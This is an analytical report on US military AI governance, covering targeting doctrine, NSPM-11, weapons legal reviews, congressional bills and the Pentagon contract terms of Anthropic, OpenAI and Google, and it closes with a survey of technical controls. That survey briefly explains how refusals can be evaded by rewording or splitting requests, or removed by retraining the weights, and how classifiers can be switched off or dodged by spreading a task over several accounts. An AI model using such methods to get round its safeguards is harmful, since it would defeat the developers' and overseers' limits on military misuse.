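Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these failings are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. In 2023, the division responsible for teaching the guidelines had permission to hire ten people, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets were in a memo and did not have the force of a department instruction.

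In April 2026, without announcing it, the armed forces revised their doctrine on targeting, which sets out how they decide what to attack. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter that foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, but the public can read only the 2018 edition and so cannot follow how the plans are changing.

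### The 2024 framework and its replacement

For about nineteen months, the US government also banned its national security agencies from using AI in certain ways. The bans were in a framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the framework covered AI well beyond weapons, so it fitted general-purpose models much better.

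Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. They also could not use it to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or let it make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained staff overseeing the estimates, and they had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

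The framework required extra precautions for uses it classed as high-impact, including testing, risk assessment and human oversight. But an agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these precautions, and several of the framework's prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful.

NSPM-11 replaced the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance issued under that memorandum, so the framework's prohibitions have probably lapsed, although NSPM-11 does not name it. Agencies may have kept some of the prohibitions in their own rules. The new memorandum forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, censorship of free speech and the embedding of ideological bias. It contains nothing specific on casualty estimates, biometric inference or nuclear weapons, although other nuclear policy may still require a human decision.

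NSPM-11 also ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. That judgment may be premature while the detailed policy is unknown. But the earlier list clearly had little protection, since one president created it without Congress and the next was able to remove it with a single sentence.

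### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is much harder to change. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to buyers as well as makers, so a government cannot rely on the seller's assurance that a weapon is lawful. A state can leave the protocol, but its withdrawal takes effect only after a year, or later if the state is in an armed conflict at that point.

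More than 170 states, including Britain, France, China and Russia, are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either. The practical difference for the US is smaller than it looks, because the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974, but it does so as a matter of national policy.

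Reviewers typically ask whether a weapon is of a kind that the law bans outright, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They assess the weapon as the state expects to use it. This method suits a new shell, which behaves much the same way every time. An AI model is harder to review because its reliability depends on the task and the setting, and its developer may update it after the review. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons again, but nobody has settled how large a change to a model would require a new review.

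It is also uncertain whether a general-purpose model needs a review. A model that drafts orders is plainly not a weapon, but one that recommends targets might be part of a "means or method of warfare". Many lawyers would favour reviewing the second kind, but states disagree. Article 36 also does not require states to publish their findings, and few do.

Lawyers are also under pressure to do the reviews faster. Under a Department of War memorandum on counter-drone weapons, they are generally to finish theirs within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Offices are also to share completed reviews. Ten days could be ample for a jammer much like one already approved, but would be very short for a weapon whose behaviour depends on a newly trained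 model.

### International declarations

Since 2023, governments have also made joint promises about military AI, none of them legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

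States that endorse the declaration agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel, and test systems for explicit, well-defined purposes. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way. The February text called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the version that states endorsed in November omitted this. NSPM-11 neither mentions the declaration nor withdraws from it, so the formal US position is unchanged.

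The call for "explicit, well-defined" uses is hard to meet with general-purpose models. A ministry can test a radar classifier against the purpose in its specification, but it cannot do the same for a chatbot that thousands of staff use however they like unless it first limits what they may ask.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague, also in February 2023. About sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action there. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number backed a more specific "blueprint for action", which affirmed that humans remain responsible for the use of military AI. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China declined.

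The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed its declaration, which set out principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed. China again declined to sign, and this time so did the United States, leaving out the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. The summits' texts have become more detailed over time, but states that sign them face no penalty for breaking their commitments.

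### Britain's policy

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares how Australia's partners, including Britain and the United States, word their policies. In a 2022 policy statement, the British government opposed systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government accepts that some weapons will use AI and has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon.

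Leaving the term undefined means nobody can escape the policy by designing a weapon that falls just outside a definition, but it also leaves outsiders without a clear test for whether a given weapon complies. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate".

Britain's rules are broader in that *JSP 936*, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, governs AI across defence and not just in weapons, including language models used for planning or office work. It requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Britain is also bound by Article 36. But the ministry can amend *JSP 936* without a vote in Parliament, so the British rules on AI itself are about as easy to change as the American ones.

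### Bills in Congress

A statute would be more durable than a directive, because repealing it takes both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. Congress has so far legislated mainly on how the Pentagon manages AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy, requires a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models the department uses.

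Interest in firmer limits grew after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. In April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that new safeguards were still a long way off. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a "five-second rule" to give operators time to think before approving a machine's choice. This would prevent the fastest automatic approvals, but five seconds is not long enough to check where a recommendation came from.

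Several Democratic senators introduced bills in the following weeks, and their definitions differ in ways that matter for suppliers. S. 4656 uses nearly the same definition of an autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act (U.S. Senate, *HALO Act Text*, 2026) covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The word "or" makes the HALO Act's definition much broader, since a weapon that only identifies targets by itself would count even if a person chose among them and fired. S. 4682 requires human judgment for any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates, which would include a purchased general-purpose model.

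The most advanced proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which the committee sent to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the text as largely based on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It would:

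- write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the existing review process into law;
- require that people can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- create a repository of failures and near misses;
- ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The House version is weaker still. It tells the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, but lets it decide most of the details.

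None of this was law by early December 2026. The House passed its version in July, but the Senate never voted on its committee's text because Democrats objected to the level of defence spending and to the conflict with Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Staff began merging the two bills in September. The article does not list AI among the main disputes, so the AI provisions could be kept or dropped in a bargain over other matters. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported at the start of December that the act was in final negotiations and that leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding bill. If this Congress ends without passing the act, the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers, will have to start again.

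### Who should write the rules

The Trump administration holds that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how armed forces use AI. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that US forces depend on, block its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy.

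There are good arguments for letting the military, rather than its suppliers, set the rules for how it uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Commanders answer for unlawful orders and may know facts that a company does not. If every supplier set its own terms, a unit might have to follow different rules depending on which model it was using. A company that could shut off a model during an operation would also have power over soldiers' lives, which no democracy should want to give it.

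But the last of these points concerns a supplier that interferes after the sale, and is much weaker against one that states its limits beforehand and lets the government buy elsewhere. Governments routinely accept suppliers' terms on warranties and intellectual property without losing control of their armed forces.

The usual objection to leaving these rules to the government is that the officials who control them are often the ones they are supposed to restrain. A defence secretary can reissue Directive 3000.09 without a vote, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior review. By its own terms, NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, as is standard for presidential memoranda. A contract that refers to the directive may give no firmer protection than the directive itself, unless it specifies which version applies.

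Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026, shows how far the executive can go without new legislation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the president may create the command under existing law, although some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require action by Congress. If Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary can delegate the authorities already available, according to an internal memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

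The argument from democracy therefore supports limits set by Congress at least as well as limits set by the Pentagon. A public statute would bind the customer equally whichever company supplied the AI, and it would remain in force when the defense secretary changed. It would also relieve companies of writing rules for war, which few of them are suited to do. The statute would still require judgment, because the Senate text keeps the word "appropriate" and much would depend on how officials applied it. It would also need people to check compliance. The Senate committee gives that work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

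## Contract terms for military customers

Until Congress passes such a statute, most limits on how the US military may use a commercial model come from the contract for that model. The contract typically adapts the developer's public usage policy for the military customer, and how much of the policy still applies can depend on a few phrases. Since early 2026, court records, a company post and press reports have revealed enough of these phrases to compare three suppliers.

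### Anthropic's addendum

Anthropic has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the federal appeals court in Washington. When the Department of War began using Claude Gov, Anthropic kept its general policy and attached an addendum for government customers. In a separate case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the resulting terms in August 2026 as permitting offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but still banning mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

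Both prohibitions are fairly narrow. The surveillance ban does not protect foreigners, and probably does not protect an individual American whom an agency has singled out. The weapons ban allows autonomous systems that do not kill, and models that recommend targets to a person who then decides. The court only summarised the terms, so it is unclear how they apply to borderline cases, such as a defensive gun that automatically fires at incoming aircraft.

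The department did not object to these restrictions at first. While they were in force, one of its agencies granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its offer was therefore more permissive than the department's existing contract.

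### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Secretary Hegseth soon made the same demand of every supplier. In his 9 January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. A developer could not avoid these terms by selling only through an integrator, because the integrator's contract would need the same language.

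The instruction deals mainly with usage policies, which are promises by the customer, and much less with technical safeguards. Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, but did not tell suppliers to remove every filter or trained refusal. A supplier could therefore accept the contract language and still keep control of its safeguards, as OpenAI says it did.

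A promise to use a model lawfully places no new limit on the government, which has to obey the law anyway. The main effect of an "any lawful use" clause is to stop the supplier from objecting to lawful uses it considers dangerous or wrong. The clause might also let the supplier claim a breach of contract if the military customer broke the law and the supplier found out.

The meaning of "lawful" can also change during the contract, because most American rules on military AI are policies that the customer can rewrite, not statutes. The same memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, though Hegseth did not specify whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09. He also ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

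A law firm discussed the memorandum on LexBlog when the department had not released its standard clause. The firm interpreted Hegseth's position as allowing no usage limits beyond those in statute. In a speech three days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department".

### A similar clause for civilian agencies

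The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed similar language for its own contracts in March 2026. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a supplier to give the government an irrevocable licence to use its system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The draft clause would also have overridden any conflicting supplier policy, so it could have cancelled part of a usage policy without mentioning it. However, it would have allowed an agency and a supplier to agree on different licence terms for a particular order.

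GSA's draft went further than Hegseth's memorandum by barring a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It would not have required the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights, so a refusal that the developer had trained into the model could apparently have stayed, but a separate filter enforcing the developer's own policy would have had to be removed.

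Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), sent to GSA in April, expressed "grave concerns" about the draft. Industry also objected, mainly to the draft's breadth, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract. GSA also removed the sentence on refusals, according to the legal alert *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

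GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that it applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. The government can suspend its use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that suppliers must offer commercially reasonable means for human oversight and intervention.

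The civilian and military buyers' positions thus diverged within a few months. One likely reason is that GSA invited public comments twice and heard from many suppliers of ordinary office software, while the Pentagon negotiated privately with a handful of developers competing for the same work.

### What OpenAI's contract says about weapons

OpenAI agreed terms for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added new clauses on 2 March. It described three red lines: its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring.

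The contract starts by permitting use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department decides what its operations require, so that condition restrains it very little. The protocols might restrain it more, but the published extracts do not identify them. Any firmer limit has to come from the contract's later sentences.

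Under the sentence on weapons, the model will not be used to "independently direct" autonomous weapons. This would most clearly cover a model that chose targets and ordered attacks without any human involvement. It would not normally cover a model that ranks targets for an officer, even if the officer approves nearly every suggestion. The wording is harder to apply when a commander assigns an area and a type of target, then leaves the model to direct a group of drones. The model picks each target by itself, but the department could argue that the model is carrying out the commander's decision and is not acting "independently".

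The sentence then limits the prohibition to "any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This condition is the most important difference between the contract and OpenAI's public red line, which rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether. The contract rules it out only where another rule already requires human control.

Directive 3000.09 may not require human control, because its standard is "appropriate" human judgment, which the US government does not equate with manual control. A department lawyer could therefore argue that a properly approved autonomous weapon never meets the condition. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the parties must have intended the sentence to have some effect, and that it would have almost none if "judgment" and "control" were treated as unrelated. That argument is reasonable, but a supplier that wanted a person to approve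 every strike could have asked for a clause requiring it.

The same condition applies to other high-stakes decisions. The model may not take over a decision that requires a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". The clause does not require approval where no existing rule does.

Another sentence in the agreement cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and requires rigorous testing before any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This gives OpenAI contractual grounds to object to an untested weapon. It also shows that the parties considered the use of AI in such systems, even though OpenAI says its models cannot power autonomous weapons under the agreement.

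OpenAI bases that assurance largely on supplying the model only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. If so, cloud-only delivery does more to enforce the red line on weapons than the contract's wording does.

### What it says about surveillance

The February text required any handling of private information for intelligence purposes to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and with several named surveillance laws and directives. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons, a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents. It allowed any domestic law enforcement use that the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the armed forces as police, and other laws permit.

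The words "unconstrained" and "private" left large gaps in the February text. Monitoring under even loose internal rules is arguably not "unconstrained", and "private information" might not include location records or shopping histories that companies sell openly. US law does not generally require an agency to get a warrant for data it can buy, so the department might have been able to buy such data and search it with a model while complying with existing law.

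The additions of 2 March are much better. They state that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Deliberately tracking even one American would violate this ban, so OpenAI's wording is broader in this respect than Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance, at least as the court summarised it.

The word "intentionally" narrows the ban again. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign group's contacts, and it compiles profiles of hundreds of Americans who had exchanged messages with members, the department could say that it collected the Americans' details incidentally. Anthropic had warned the department about a similar problem, that using Claude could gather "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A ban on all accidental collection would be difficult to obey, but the contract could have required the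 department to delete or report such material, and the published clauses require neither.

The second addition, on purchased data, states that the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal information. A stated understanding is less direct than a promise, but it would still be strong evidence in a dispute about what the parties agreed. This is the most valuable sentence in the published contract because it appears to restrict something the law often allows.

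The opening words of the first addition, "Consistent with applicable laws", make that less certain. They could mean that the ban fits the law, or that it goes no further than the law. OpenAI has the better argument, because the specific reference to purchased data would achieve little under the second reading, but the clause would have been safer without the phrase.

OpenAI also reported that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. Supplying them would require a new agreement. The affirmation appears in OpenAI's description but not in the two clauses it quoted on 2 March, so it is unclear whether it is a term of the contract. Even if it is, it would not cover intelligence work done outside those agencies, such as by the staffs of military commands. The contract's paragraph on intelligence activities suggests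 that OpenAI expected some of that work to continue.

### Does the contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". On this account, if the government later relaxed a rule, the department would still have to meet the old standard when using OpenAI's models. This would be a valuable protection because presidents and defence secretaries can easily change policy.

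The published wording supports the claim for only one requirement. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by date, "dtd 25 January 2023", so a later version should not automatically replace the testing standard in that sentence. The date matters because NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive.

But the date is in the sentence on testing, and the separate restriction on weapons has no date. That restriction depends on whether policy "requires human control", which would naturally be read as the policy in force when the department used the model. If the department had withdrawn a requirement for human control by then, the restriction would no longer apply to that case.

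The surveillance clauses have the same weakness. They refer to "applicable" laws and directives, which would usually mean those that apply at the time. The contract names the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the years only identify the statutes, which Congress has amended many times, and don't limit the contract to the original versions. The contract also names Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities, without specifying a version.

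OpenAI published only extracts, so another clause might freeze all of these rules. But it presented the extracts as the "relevant language", which should have included a general freeze. On the available wording, OpenAI's claim is probably right about weapons testing and unproven for the rest. The March ban on tracking Americans with purchased data is stronger because it describes the forbidden conduct directly. It should survive a change in the law unless its opening words tie it to whatever the law allows.

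OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, as with any other, if the department broke the terms. It also says it keeps full control of its technical safeguards and will involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memorandum that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor hours after losing the same customer, so his opinion is weak evidence. The extracts do support the narrower criticism that OpenAI's public red lines are firmer than several of the clauses meant to carry them out.

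### Google's reported terms

Google extended an existing Pentagon agreement to classified work in April 2026. Its terms are known from press reports, chiefly one by The Information that relied on an unnamed source. Without the full contract, outsiders cannot check whether other parts of it qualify the quoted phrases.

In *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*, Schoon summarises a report by The Information that the Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The deal gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

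Press accounts describe the limits in the agreement as uses for which the system "is not intended". This is weaker than saying that the customer shall not use it in those ways. A car maker may say that a family car is not intended for racing, but an owner who races it has not necessarily broken a promise. Axios reported that Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner made a similar criticism, saying his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A court might still treat a statement of intended use as evidence of what the parties agreed, but such a statement would be a poor basis for stopping a use that the contract elsewhere calls lawful.

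Google's public statement, which Schoon quotes, is also ambiguous. It opposes using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". The final phrase could apply only to weapons, or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight would be acceptable, which is probably not how most readers would understand the statement.

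The duty to help adjust filters could matter more than the wording on intended use, because weakening filters removes a limit that works without anyone having to notice a breach. Some adjustments are legitimate, since an ordinary commercial filter may block a summary of a report about an enemy's chemical weapons. Much depends on whether Google can decline changes it considers unsafe, and the reports do not establish that it can.

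More than 600 Google employees had urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject the agreement, arguing that refusing classified work was the only way to make sure nobody misused Google's AI. That is too strong as a general rule, because a supplier that operates the safeguards itself can keep some control over a classified system. The argument is more persuasive against terms that let the customer ask for changes to those safeguards.

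The three sets of terms compare as follows.

| | Anthropic, as of January 2026 | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Court's summary | Extracts published by OpenAI | Press reports |
| Prohibited use | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data; independently directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, reportedly as uses that are "not intended" |
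| Governing standard | Anthropic's usage policy, with a government addendum | All lawful purposes, with specific limits | Any lawful government purpose |
| Control of safeguards | Limited monitor that Anthropic cannot see or use to intervene | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google must help adjust filters at the government's request |
| Remedy for a breach | Contractual only; no technical enforcement | OpenAI says it could terminate | None reported; no veto over lawful operations |

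Anthropic had the clearest prohibitions but little power to detect a breach. OpenAI accepted more qualifications to its prohibitions in exchange for technical control. Google's reported terms include weaker prohibitions and less technical control than OpenAI's.

Elon Musk's xAI is the other large developer on the department's networks. Hegseth announced plans to put its Grok models on both classified and unclassified systems, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*. The terms are not public, but they probably include "any lawful use" language, given the January memorandum and Hegseth's remark to Anthropic that other vendors had not raised its concerns. By late April, Anthropic was the only major AI developer without a new Pentagon deal, according to Axios.

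### The dispute over a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the company wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Their objection would be serious if a supplier could interrupt a mission.

Anthropic has no technical means of seeing the department's prompts, or of altering or shutting down a model after delivery, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. By the time the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its August order, the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a "backdoor" into deployed models.

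Michael based his claim about an approval role on a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. The court pointed out that Michael was describing an offer to permit exceptions, which would have made the prohibitions more flexible.

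A ban with an exception that requires a phone call to the company allows more than a ban with no exception. But an officer under attack may have no time to call, and the exception would then be useless when the department needed it most. A better clause would define the emergency in advance and let the commander act first and report later.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive made the comment to a software supplier, and the court record does not show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

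The two prohibitions are a veto only in the sense that any agreed restriction is one, and the department was free to refuse them. Even so, restrictions with unclear limits can cause trouble during an operation. For example, a company and a ministry could disagree in good faith about whether letting a system fire at a large group of incoming drones is "lethal autonomous warfare", and the commander would need an answer quickly. An "any lawful use" clause avoids this problem by leaving the interpretation to the department's own lawyers.

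However, the same objection applies to OpenAI's contract. Someone has to decide what "independently" and "intentionally" mean, and OpenAI keeps control of safeguards that could block a request. The department condemned Anthropic's terms and within hours accepted OpenAI's original terms, which already included "independently". It then agreed to "intentionally" in the additions of 2 March. Concern about operational interference therefore cannot fully explain why the department treated the two companies differently.

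### Where the law may be behind

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its prohibitions. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it did not consider Claude reliable enough. A mistake could kill American service members or civilians, and Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. A developer is well placed to make this argument, which does not depend on whether the use is lawful. The argument concerns current models, so better test results could eventually resolve the objection.

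The objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. Anthropic told the department that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". An agency might lawfully obtain location data, public posts and purchase records for millions of people, but in the past it would have needed an impractical number of analysts to turn them into a profile of each person. A general-purpose model could do much of that work cheaply, even though the rules for obtaining the data had not changed. An "any lawful use" term would permit such profiling unless another law prohibited it.

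According to OpenAI, the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use its models for it. If that is correct, Anthropic's prohibition would have restricted the department very little. The department could answer that a promise not to break the law is unnecessary, and that accepting a supplier's definition of surveillance might restrict lawful and useful activities, such as searching large data sets for foreign agents who communicate with Americans.

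A fair objection to a company filling gaps in the law is that Anthropic can restrict only its own models, while a statute would cover every supplier's. That is a reason to want legislation, but it does not show that a supplier should drop a limit while the gap remains.

OpenAI's additions of 2 March are the best evidence that the two positions were closer than the public argument suggested. Three days after Hegseth insisted on unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, the department accepted wording on purchased data that seems to go beyond existing law. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about their latest draft, "I think we are very close here." The department may have believed that OpenAI's clauses merely restated the law, in which case it had conceded nothing in principle. But if an agency wanted to track Americans with commercially purchased data that it could lawfully use, the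 clauses would give OpenAI a stronger contractual argument against it than "any lawful use" would.

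## Separate models, hosting and monitoring

A contractual ban on a use does not by itself prevent that use. Developers can back it up with technical controls by training a different model for the military, filtering its prompts and answers, and choosing whose computers it runs on. OpenAI defended its 2026 agreement with the Department of War largely by arguing that technical controls protect its red lines better than a usage policy could. How much they protect depends mainly on who operates them once the model is in use.

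### The controls, one at a time

A developer can train a separate variant of its model for government work, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. This lets the developer answer an army engineer's questions about explosives without giving the public the same answers. The developer controls the training, but the customer can press for particular behaviour. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit showing that the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". A separate variant therefore does little to limit the customer who ordered it. The public could also get the restricted answers if someone leaks the weights or gives civilians access.

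Not every government edition is a new model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the department's platform, which three million civilian and military staff use. "Custom" could describe the software around the model rather than its training. The customer also controls when such a product becomes available. OpenAI made its announcement in February, but the Pentagon did not approve an OpenAI product for unclassified work until the end of August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

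A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and these refusals go wherever the weights go, including onto networks that the developer cannot see. Refusals work best when a user plainly asks for something forbidden and badly when the request doesn't reveal its purpose. A request to sort a list of names and addresses looks the same whether the list is for a charity appeal or an air strike. Users can often get round refusals by rewording a request or splitting it up, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

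A classifier is a separate program that scores prompts or answers for signs of a forbidden use. Its operator can set it to block a request, alert a person or just keep a record. It can look for patterns across many requests, and the operator can update it without retraining the model. But whoever runs the server can switch it off. A classifier misses uses that leave no trace in the text, and a user can hide a task by spreading it over several accounts.

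When the supplier hosts the model in its own cloud, the customer sends prompts and receives answers but never holds the weights, so it cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals. The supplier can keep its classifiers running and, as a last resort, cut off access. But it has no control over an answer once it has left the server. If the model runs in another company's cloud, that company has these powers unless the supplier has kept them by agreement.

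Armed forces do secret work on networks isolated from the public internet. Isolation protects prompts and answers from spies and keeps civilians away from the military version of a model. The government decides who and what may enter the network, so the main threat is a careless or disloyal insider. Isolation usually makes a supplier's red lines harder to enforce, because the supplier, like other outsiders, can't see how the model is used. A cloud can be part of a classified network, but the supplier can then monitor its model only if the government lets its staff and software inside.

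Company staff with security clearances can fill part of that gap. They can explain a model's failures to officers, notice that a project is drifting towards a forbidden use, and object early. The company pays them, but the government grants and can withdraw their clearances. They see only the projects they work on, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling uncleared colleagues what they saw.

### Claude Gov and OpenAI's cloud

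Anthropic has almost no part in running Claude Gov after delivery. According to the August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. The department and outside cloud providers then test its security and evaluate it with prompts that mimic real tasks, comparing its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests. The model does not change after that. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which would go through the same tests.

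Anthropic cannot read the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor, and the monitor cannot block anything, so the company's two prohibitions depend on the contract alone. The department's own auditors could still find the scores useful if they have access.

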